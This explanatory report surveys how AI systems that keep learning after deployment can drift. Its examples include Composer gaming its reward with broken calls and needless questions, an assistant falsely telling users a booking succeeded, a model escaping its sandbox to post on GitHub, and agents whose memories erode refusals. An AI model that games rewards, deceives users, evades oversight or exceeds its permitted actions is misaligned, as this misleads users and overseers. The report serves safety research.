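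An attempt with a 70% chance of success has an expected score of 0.4, but at 30% the expected score falls to −0.4. A broken call gets no score, so it is the better option whenever an attempt is more likely to fail than succeed. Cursor never rewarded broken calls, but training kept making genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely. Broken calls became more likely as a result, because they were never penalized.

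Tab's reward had the same structure. Silence scored 0, and the designers wanted the model to stay silent when a suggestion would probably fail. With Composer, however, the user had asked for something and got nothing, and the failure didn't appear in the training data. Cursor's staff fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, a genuine attempt is never worse, because its expected score, 2p − 1, is at least −1.

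Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because code it had not written could not lower its score. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function did not penalize asking too many. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if staff had not noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward function. The company has not published the new formula.

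Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also easier to catch, and they compare each attempted hack to a bug report. Real users are trying to get something done and will object, whereas a simulator only records a high score. The argument is partly convincing, but staff found the clarifying-question hack by monitoring, and a user may mistake one more polite question for diligence. At the fastest release rate, a fault that staff took a week to notice could pass through more than 30 checkpoints.

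The people in this process look for odd patterns in the model's behaviour and then change the rule that scores it, rather than correcting individual answers as a mentor would. That seems to suit a product with so much traffic, as long as the odd pattern shows up in something the company measures.

### Users who are easy to win over

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when harmful behaviour can win a user's approval. They used language models to simulate the users because testing on real people would be expensive and raise ethical problems. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the researchers trained the assistant towards conversations that the simulated users had rated especially good and away from those rated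 especially bad, then used the new version in the next round. The training method needs only single ratings, so a company could apply it to ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

The assistant was trained on four kinds of conversation. In one, a user asked it to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. After training, the assistant told them the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In the other three, it learned to agree with political views however extreme, to nudge undecided people towards harmful choices, and to encourage users of a therapy-style chat who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. It behaved almost entirely well at first, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

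The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. These users rewarded the assistant for encouraging their harmful habits, while the others gave better ratings to sound advice. Background details hinted at each user's character. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the rest appropriate advice. Only an assistant that treats the two groups differently can please everyone, because encouraging everybody would lose the approval of 98 users in 100 and encouraging nobody would lose the approval of the other two.

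Such behaviour is hard for a moderator to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible user at all, and the average rating gives no cause for concern. Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change in the harmful models. With 2% of users susceptible, the scores were no different from those of the original model.

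One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training, up to 75% of the data. This reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats only slightly, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, though no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the therapy chats, the filter caught most harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones it missed. In the booking task, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned instead to steer people away from booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

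These results show what training on user approval can produce, but not how often that happens in practice. The researchers chose how susceptible the users would be, and they call one of the four setups unrealistic because the harmful choice always turned out well for the user. The largest model they tested had 27 billion weights.

Data from real users make the premise more plausible. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and separately more than 500,000 that users had rated. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's story of persecution, and in others it wrote every message the user sent to a romantic partner. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred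 in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But users gave a thumbs-up to moderate and severe cases more often than to the average conversation. The study can't show whether those users would have liked a better reply even more, because they never saw one.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, and used the reward model to choose among them. This did not greatly change how often the chosen replies were harmful. Training on broader aims had apparently kept the reward model from strongly favouring such replies, but had not taught it to reject them.

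Paid trainers are less exposed to this problem than users are. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Trainers who hold long conversations with the system lose some of this protection, because their messages reveal what persuades them. Such conversations are also how a mentor gets to know a learner, so a company that wants a close relationship between trainer and system should have somebody else judge the results.

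### A learner that can influence its own lessons

A system may also be able to influence the goal its trainers give it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child choosing between banking and medicine, who will adopt whichever goal a parent names. Success in banking is easier, so the child can expect a reward of 10 if the goal is to be a banker and 1 if it is to be a doctor.

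Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who maximises reward will ask the mother. Her answer teaches the child nothing, because the child chose it by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. The child will even give up reward to rig it. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point, the child still gets 9 that way, compared with 1 from asking the father, although the lost point is a waste under either goal.

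A child may also refuse to learn. Suppose the child knows that both parents would say "doctor". Until the child asks, the learning rule treats each career as having a 50% chance of being right, so going straight into banking seems worth half of 10, or 5. Asking would reduce the best possible reward to 1, so the child doesn't ask. The researchers programmed a learner in a small simulated grid, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and it behaved the same way. It earned 4.9 by its own calculation, but −0.1 by the goal the parents would have named.

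Composer's hacks had a similar result, since broken calls and clarifying questions both kept the model from receiving a verdict on its work. The child in the example knows how the lesson works and plans around it, but Composer's training could have produced the same avoidance without any planning. With or without planning, a bank agent that could choose its reviewers might learn to send doubtful cases to the most lenient one. The bank can prevent this simple version by assigning the reviewers itself.

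The more general remedy is to make the goal a fact that the learner can discover but not change. If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals the right goal, and the child gains nothing by choosing between them. If they may disagree, the designer can define the goal as what the mother would say if asked, whatever the child does. In the simulations, learners with this goal stopped avoiding questions and stopped asking ones whose answers they already knew. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to a goal sealed in an envelope an hour ago, which the learner can no longer affect. If the goal were instead whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, the learner could write the goal itself.

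This remedy conflicts with the idea of human trainers. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, and trainers are there to modify it. A developer who fixes the goal in advance gives up the chance to correct it later. A definition such as "what the mother would say" also requires a precise account of who counts as the mother and what counts as asking, which the researchers leave open. Their results apply to idealised agents that know how their own learning works, so they don't show how close today's chatbots come to this behaviour.

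### Judging again later

Defenders of human feedback can reply that much of the trouble comes from collecting it too early or from the wrong people. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that ratings given during an interaction favour immediate approval and calls for methods that account for how people's judgements change. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

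The best experimental support comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained shopping assistants in two ways. Raters judged one assistant as soon as each conversation ended, and judged the other only after learning whether the product met the customer's needs. Language models acted as the raters and simulated the outcomes. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell, partly because the assistant learned to claim features that the products didn't have.

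The researchers then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask about features and prices. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product, with the researchers counting a return as regret.

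| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants. The method works even though the outcomes in training are simulated, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant tells the customer. Exaggerating won't make the product any better when the rater sees the result.

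Shopping is an easy case, though, because a television's resolution is a matter of fact, and participants learned within minutes whether it was 8K. Someone who takes advice about a marriage may never find out what would have happened otherwise. In the Claude data, users who had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret gave far fewer thumbs-up than average, so people do revise their opinion when they notice harm. But users who had adopted a false belief during the conversation gave more thumbs-up than average, and most of those who acted on such a belief went on believing it, so asking them again a month later might produce the same answer.

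Long-term measures such as retention can reward the wrong thing, just as approval can. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in their second week, but they caution that retention is difficult for a reward model to predict. Sharma and colleagues describe people who consulted Claude before almost every decision, including whether to shower or eat first. Such users return every day, so a company that rewarded retention would train its model to create more of them.

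Some evidence supports using expert judgement. Feedback from paid raters improved BlenderBot 3x's reward model far more per message than feedback from the public did, and OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o before its release. But professional raters can also prefer agreeable answers, and Shapira and colleagues' analysis applies to them as much as to users. Experts are more useful when they have time to check the facts and know how the case turned out.

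A bank is well placed to give them both. A week after the agent cancels a card, the bank's records show whether the customer disputed the charge, ordered a replacement or complained. Trainers who scored the conversation with those records could mark the agent down for a needless cancellation that had pleased the customer but left her without a card.

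## What continued learning does to earlier safety training

New learning can undo what a developer taught a system earlier, even if every new lesson is correct and nobody is trying to mislead the system. Most language models go through safety training before release, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests and stay within set limits. Suppose trainers teach the bank agent to settle disputes faster. It may also become more likely to change an address for a caller who can't prove who he is, but the trainers will notice only that disputes are settled faster. Since 2025, several research groups have measured this drift, a gradual change in behaviour that nobody chose, in agents that learn from their own work.

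### Why the loss is easy to miss

Refusing a request and carrying one out depend on many of the same weights, so training that makes a model better at finishing tasks can also make it less inclined to refuse. Suppose a model's odds of refusing are 20 to 1 for a harmful request and 1 to 150 for a harmless one, and that training on harmless tasks divides both odds by eight. The model now refuses about one harmless request in 1,200 instead of one in 150, which looks like a slight improvement, but it also refuses only 71% of harmful requests, down from 95%. Trainers who handle only harmless requests never see this drop, and nothing in their data counteracts it.

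*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that further training on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety, and suggests that the training itself is partly the cause. It adds that most methods for preventing forgetting protect the tasks a model has learned rather than its refusals.

Stored memory can also weaken the effects of earlier safety training, even if the weights don't change, because notes on how to finish a task seldom include guidance on when not to do it.

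### Models that retrained themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improve themselves by retraining their weights, storing memories, making tools or rearranging the steps of their work. No person guided the learning in any of these experiments, so they show only what can happen without trainers.

To study changes to the weights, the team tested four Qwen models with 7 or 14 billion weights that had learned by a method called Absolute Zero, in which a model invents programming problems, solves them and receives a reward when a program confirms the solution. All four models became less safe on standard tests, including HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The researchers also ran the training themselves for 200 steps, tested the model every ten steps and found that safety declined gradually. The models' skills improved meanwhile, and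 one model's score on a maths test rose from 64.8% to 74.4%.

Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in one model's practice problems. They then trained the original version of that model to imitate its correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained version gave safe replies to 52.25% of harmful requests, compared with 63.5% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that training by demonstration doesn't necessarily preserve earlier safety training better than training by reward.

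SEAgent, an agent that operates computer programs, retrains on tasks chosen to address its recent failures. Before this training it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, and afterwards it did neither. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that SEAgent's rate of unsafe actions on a test of these risks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Its success rate in a word processor also rose, from 4.4% to 31.8%, and an agent that can hardly use a program can't do much harm with it. Greater skill may therefore explain part of the rise in unsafe actions, but it doesn't explain why SEAgent stopped refusing harmful instructions.

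### Memories of harmless work

Shao and colleagues found a larger loss in a coding agent whose weights never changed. The agent, built on a Qwen model with 480 billion weights, worked through three rounds of real software bugs and wrote down strategies that had helped. Before those rounds, it refused 99.4% of 160 requests for malicious code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It also fixed 60% of a sample of 50 ordinary bugs, up from 46%.

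Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same effect in seven models. The agents collected memories from 812 harmless tasks on websites and 269 harmless chores in a simulated household. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests, such as pouring water on an alarm clock and turning it on. The table shows the share of these requests that succeeded for four of the models.

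| Model | Web, before | Web, after | Household, before | Household, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 23% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

The web figures come from 100 requests, so the rise for Claude, taken alone, could be due to chance. But the rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and test, by 1.8 to 14 points.

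The length of a prompt alone can also make a model behave worse. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues removed the memories and lengthened the agent's instructions by the same amount. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful web requests originally, 51% with memories it had gathered as it went along, and 38% with the longer instructions. The increase therefore came from the memories' content, and agents that read more memories at a time behaved worse.

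When agents kept adding memories while they worked, the rate rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, the rate for one Qwen model rose from about 52% to just over 55%. The increase was small, but the problem showed no sign of going away on its own.

The researchers also read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Usually the memories had supplied a general procedure, or an action that was safe in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something. In the household tests, however, 18% to 39% of the cases reflected greater competence rather than less caution. The memories had taught the agent the correct output format, so a plan that would previously have failed now worked.

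No trainer chose what these agents remembered, but a moderator who read the memories one by one would probably have approved them all, because each described a harmless task done well. The harm appeared only when the agent used the memories on a different kind of request, so a moderator would also have had to test the agent to find it.

Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was steady until round 60, then its safety dropped sharply. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The team also wrote memories for 40 cases in which the action rated highest in the past was wrong for the current customer or patient. In one run, GPT-5 chose an unsafe action in 14 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. None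 of the seven models tested chose an unsafe action without the memories. These cases show how easily biased ratings can mislead an agent, but not how often real ratings are that biased.

### Rules, tools and workflows

An agent that can rewrite its own standing instructions may turn a preference from one task into a rule for every task. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in personal assistants built on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each assistant worked with 89 files about a fictional woman's email, calendar, health and money. In five ordinary tasks, it received feedback, had up to three attempts and could change its instructions, how it handled memory or its tools. The researchers then switched learning off and gave it five more tasks, each with a safety limit that it could respect while still doing the job.

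Another language model wrote the feedback, which was meant to resemble a user's. It covered only how well the assistant had completed the task, and the assistant never saw its safety scores. So the experiment tests feedback that leaves out safety, which may well be like the feedback from a thumbs-up button but not like a careful trainer's.

Assistants that had learned failed 43.9% of 720 safety tests, while unchanged copies failed none. This comparison greatly exaggerates the usual difference, because the researchers rewrote tasks to find failures and looked for tests that the unchanged copy passed. Across all the versions they tried, the assistants that had learned failed 32% of the time and the unchanged copies 24%. This eight-point gap is a fairer estimate of what learning added, although it also comes from a search for failures. Learning also raised the completion rate in the 720 selected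 tests from 35.7% to 47.2%.

In one case, Grok 4.3 wrote a permanent instruction to include the user's insurance numbers in every administrative document. Later the user asked for a message telling a friend that she might be late for dinner, and the request also asked for her insurance and bank account numbers to be included. The test was whether the assistant would withhold them. It included them, while the unchanged copy left them out.

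Changes to tools led to the most failures, in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for changed instructions and 37.1% for changed memory. One assistant made a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, though it should have hidden them by default. In a separate experiment by Shao and colleagues, agents made a tool for one task and could then reuse it where security mattered. On average, they behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases. But the team had no version of the agent from before it learned to make tools for comparison, so this figure may reflect ordinary carelessness rather than lost safety training.

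Rearranging a workflow can weaken safety without changing the model's weights, memory or tools. Shao and colleagues had a program search for a better way to organise a Qwen model's work on programming problems. The best version wrote three answers and had the model choose among them, which raised accuracy from 81.6% to 93.3%. Refusals of malicious coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the last step tended to choose the more detailed answer. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If the last step never chooses a refusal when another answer is available, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do, which would happen about 5% of the time (0.363³) if the attempts were independent.

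### What the remedies restored

Shao and colleagues tried a remedy for each kind of change. For the retrained weights, they gave one model more safety training, using 1,000 pairs of better and worse replies. They told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the last step to avoid unsafe answers.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested automatic checks on skills, the procedures an agent saves for later use. Their agents learned partly from malicious tasks. For example, a user might ask for a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and have the agent save it as the standard one. When somebody later makes an innocent request for the standard script, the agent leaks the settings again.

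In the checking system, SafeEvolve, one program marks the unsafe parts of each new skill and another deletes or narrows them. The system also retires skills that later lead to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a few harmless tasks.

| Remedy | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More safety training | Safe replies to harmful requests | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
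| Warning about memories | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Warning about memories | Unsafe choices in the 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Safety instruction in the workflow | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| SafeEvolve | Harm during later harmless tasks | 1.3% | 21.3% | 4.0% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | Harm during later harmless tasks | 1.3% | 21.3% | 5.3% |

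The written warnings recovered only about a quarter of the lost safety. They had little downside, and the coding agent with the warning still fixed 60% of its 50 test faults. Renewed safety training gained 3.25 points but did not return the model to its starting level. It also needed extra computing and data from outside the loop, and Shao and colleagues do not report whether it made the model worse at programming.

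SafeEvolve removed most of the added harm, but agents then completed only 40.7% of the later tasks, compared with 53.3% without the checks. With SafeEvolve-UP, they completed 52.0%. Each remedy was tested in 150 runs, so rates of 4.0% and 5.3% differ by only two runs. SecureClaw, an existing security add-on, allowed harm in seven runs, and agents using it completed 60% of the tasks, so SafeEvolve's advantage is far from clear. Agents did load unsafe skills less often with SafeEvolve, in 8.7% of tasks compared with 24.7% with SecureClaw.

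These checks were also used on an easier problem than the warnings were. A line that sends private settings to a stranger is visibly wrong, whereas the memories in Zhao and colleagues' experiment contained nothing to delete. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of later harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5% without any remedy. Harmless experience seems to cause harm mostly when someone later makes a harmful request, and the final tasks in Mao and colleagues' experiment included no such requests.

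Remembering refusals helps agents handle harmful requests safely. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 50 harmful tasks along with the harmless ones and decided by hand whether the agents would remember carrying out the harmful tasks, refusing them or some of each. A moderator would face much the same choice. Memories of carrying out harmful tasks made agents steadily less safe. Memories of refusals prevented most of that decline, even when mixed with memories of carrying out harmful tasks, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks because they refused too often. A moderator who saved only refusals could therefore make a bank agent refuse too many requests to be useful to honest customers.

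Shao and colleagues tested the risk from tools taken from the internet by hiding malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asking agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused 7.3% of the time. Adding one sentence that told it to assess a project's safety first raised this to 69.0%, though nearly a third of the infected projects still got through. Every sample contained malicious code, so the test could not show how many safe projects a warned agent would reject. The team also proposed scanning tools that agents make themselves, but did not test this.

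Das and colleagues tried to catch failures as they happened by having a program check Kimi K2.5's written reasoning before the model answered. The program caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those caused by tools, because a tool could be at fault even when the reasoning looked harmless. The method also needs access to a model's reasoning, which Grok's developer encrypts.

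Preventing the loss during training looks more promising than repairing it afterwards. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compared several methods of reducing forgetting in models with 2 to 7 billion weights that were trained on mathematics, sentiment analysis or code. DER, a form of rehearsal that replays stored examples along with the model's earlier outputs, gave the best balance of safety and usefulness, and it held up even when much of the new data was harmful. However, each model trained on only one new task, while a deployed system might go through hundreds of updates.

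### Rerunning old tests after each update

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) shows that a rule that fixes one mistake can damage other behaviour. Its agents wrote rules for themselves after failures, and a program replayed old cases before accepting each rule. Of the 383 rules the program rejected because of these replays, 211 had improved the case that prompted them but made protected behaviour worse. A trainer who looked only at the original failure would have accepted all 211. The examples concern completing tasks correctly rather than refusing harmful ones.

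Trainers therefore need a fixed set of safety tests before the first update, and they should rerun it after every update, including those that seem unrelated to safety. For the bank agent, the set would include callers who fail identity checks and customers who ask about other people's accounts. It should also include honest requests that sound suspicious, since several remedies made agents less useful.

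The tests have to cover the whole agent, with its current memories, tools and workflow. The coding agent lost nearly half its refusals while its weights stayed the same, so a test of the model alone would have missed the loss. The old cases must also run to the end. In one set of airline tasks, a wrong setting in the self-healing system ended many replays before the behaviour being tested could appear.

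Detecting small losses requires large test sets. If refusals fall from 95% to 90%, a set of 100 harmful requests will show about five more failures, which could easily be chance, while a set of 2,000 will show about 100 more, which is much less likely to be chance. A slow decline like the one in Absolute Zero is another reason to keep the original version as a baseline. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also recommends looking at the records of successive updates together, because they can reveal drift that no single record shows.

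No published experiment from 2026 appears to have measured how much people would catch in such a loop, though one could exist outside the preprint literature. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that requires human review before it adopts any change to itself that produces an unusually large gain, but does not report how well the reviews work. A rule based on large gains would also miss the slow losses. The *Cross-Scenario Survey* treats as an open question whether a loop with no human input can preserve safety at all.

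*VeriPhy* (2026), a project on AI models of the physical world, lists a suitable experiment among its future plans. Researchers would deliberately add bad updates to the loop and count how many the reviewers caught that an automatic check had missed. They would also measure how long each review took and how often reviewers agreed. The main risk listed in the plan is fatigue, since tired reviewers may approve whatever they see.

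## Reviewing each update before it reaches users

Reviewers who can read only 1% of a chatbot's conversations can still approve or reject every update. The developer holds back each new checkpoint while staff compare it with the current version on a fixed set of tests. Staff then release it to a few users and monitor the results. If something goes wrong, they restore the old checkpoint. Somebody still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough to approve the update.

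### From a new checkpoint to full release

Holding an update back gives people time to inspect the data used to train it. In the bank example, a moderator might notice that 300 of the week's training examples praise the agent for leaving a card active, and that they all came from accounts opened that month. That pattern would be very hard to discover from the finished weights. Holding the update also means the tests are run on the version customers will get.

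The comparison should cover individual answers as well as totals. Suppose the old and new versions of the bank agent each fail 100 of 2,000 test requests. The new version may have fixed 40 old failures and added 40 new ones. If the new ones all involve callers who can't prove who they are, the bank shouldn't release it. Comparing answers to the same requests also shows the moderator which conversations to read first.

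A comparison of this kind helped stop a major release in September 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI dropped the release but hoped to train later models from the same base.

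Tests can find only the faults that somebody thought to test for, which is how GPT-4o's sycophancy reached users despite some testers' doubts. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use.

Releasing the update to a few users can reveal faults that nobody predicted, if they affect something the company measures. Suppose the bank agent has 100,000 conversations a day and needlessly cancels 100 cards a day, and an update doubles that number. If the bank expects 10 needless cancellations among users of the new version at the old rate and finds 20, a count of 20 or more would happen by chance only about once in 300 times. The table shows how long it would take to reach those counts.

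| Share of users with the update | Needless cancellations a day, old version | Needless cancellations a day, new version | Time until 10 extra customers lose a card | Extra customers affected in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 10 days | 7 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 1 day | 70 |
| Everyone | 100 | 200 | 2.4 hours | 700 |

In every case, ten customers lose their cards to produce the evidence. A small release helps because the harm builds up slowly while the bank works out what has happened. This matters a great deal if the bank learns that a cancellation was needless only when the customer complains a week later. But a very small release can take so long to produce evidence that staff give up waiting and release the update anyway.

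The few users also have to resemble the rest. Volunteers and employees are usually friendlier than the public, as Meta found with BlenderBot 3, so choosing users at random is better. But even a random sample may include no one who would exploit the new version, and a few days is too short to show whether users are becoming dependent on it.

Dividing users into two groups doesn't work when one group's results affect the other's. The ride company Lyft has this problem with its program for matching drivers to riders, because each match moves a driver and changes who is available for the next rider. Lyft instead used switchback experiments, in which it alternated the whole service between the old and new policies and compared the periods.

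If the update turns out to be bad, restoring the old checkpoint stops it from doing further harm. The bank also has to restore the agent's memories, tools and instructions, because any of these may contain the fault. The bank can't reverse every action the agent has taken, and the faulty version's conversations are now in the logs. Unless a moderator marks or removes them, the next update may reintroduce the fault.

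OpenAI went through most of this sequence in 2026 with a model built to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that while employees were using the model under monitoring, it behaved in ways that existing tests had not caught. In one case it was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, the safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than before, though it published no catch rate. It judged the missed actions to be minor and restored limited access. In September, *Towards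 safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document the safety of a major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would do so with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers could each veto a run, and the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that these guidelines don't cover deployment, but OpenAI wrote in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, including public release. These sources all concern a company's oversight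 of its own models, and none of them tests what happens when a model learns from the public.

### How reliable the reviewers are

An update usually reaches the reviewer after a program has tested it and reported that it passed. People in that position are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, even when evidence contradicts it. Most experiments on this have involved doctors. In a 2012 review of studies, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that wrong advice from medical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

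The effect can be much larger. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 scans in the main test. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. A moderator who has seen 50 good updates in a row may trust the next one too readily for the same reason.

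Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known case against relying on such reviewers. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and finds two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies ask. They defer to the algorithm even after training, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse. Second, when oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives officials false confidence in a faulty algorithm and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm. In Hindi (2025), in *Green*, he adds that overseers also struggle because they often have many cases and little time.

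Green's evidence concerns people who review one decision after another, such as whether to detain a defendant. Someone who reviews updates has fewer decisions to make and can spend a day on each. But a mistake can do more harm, because a bad update affects every customer, not mainly one person. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, to produce evidence that any human oversight works, and to submit both to the public for approval. A company could hold itself to the requirement for evidence by measuring how many bad updates its reviewers catch.

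Defenders of human review reply that it fails because companies do it badly, and that reviewers would do better with the authority to stop releases, proper training and regular practice on planted errors. Reviewers do need that authority, because without it they can only give advice. But it doesn't help a reviewer who trusts the program's output, and it makes mistaken rejections do more harm. If 5 of every 100 updates are bad, and a reviewer stops 60% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones, she stops three bad updates and nine or ten good ones. For a bank this is probably worthwhile, because a good update that she rejects by mistake can go out a week later.

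The evidence for training is fairly weak. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Because every doctor had the training, the study can't show how much it helped, but it does show that erroneous advice still had a large effect on doctors who had taken it.

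The evidence for planting errors is better, though it comes from a simpler task. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search bags for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything become more willing to answer that nothing is there. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback made people more careful during the long periods when targets were rare. Airports use a related method, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

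Bad updates are presumably rare too, so the same method should help. However, the practice also led people to raise more false alarms, because it made them more willing to report a target without making them better at telling targets from clutter. Finding a fault in an update takes longer than finding a hammer in a picture, and may require knowing the bank's rules. Nobody seems to have tested whether practice works as well for reviewing updates.

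Planted errors can measure reviewers' performance even if they don't improve it. If the bank slips ten faulty updates into a year's reviews and the moderator catches eight, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. That range is wide, but most companies have no figure at all. The bank would have to plant several kinds of fault, including some that the automatic tests miss, or it would only learn whether she reads the test results. Like the tests, planted errors can cover only faults that somebody has thought of.

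The order of the review steps also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues had people judge criminal defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Wrong support harmed people's judgements more when they saw it before making their own than when they saw it afterwards. A moderator could therefore read a sample of the new version's answers and write down a verdict before opening the test report. This takes almost no extra effort and doesn't depend on anyone making a point of being sceptical.

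### The case for updating automatically

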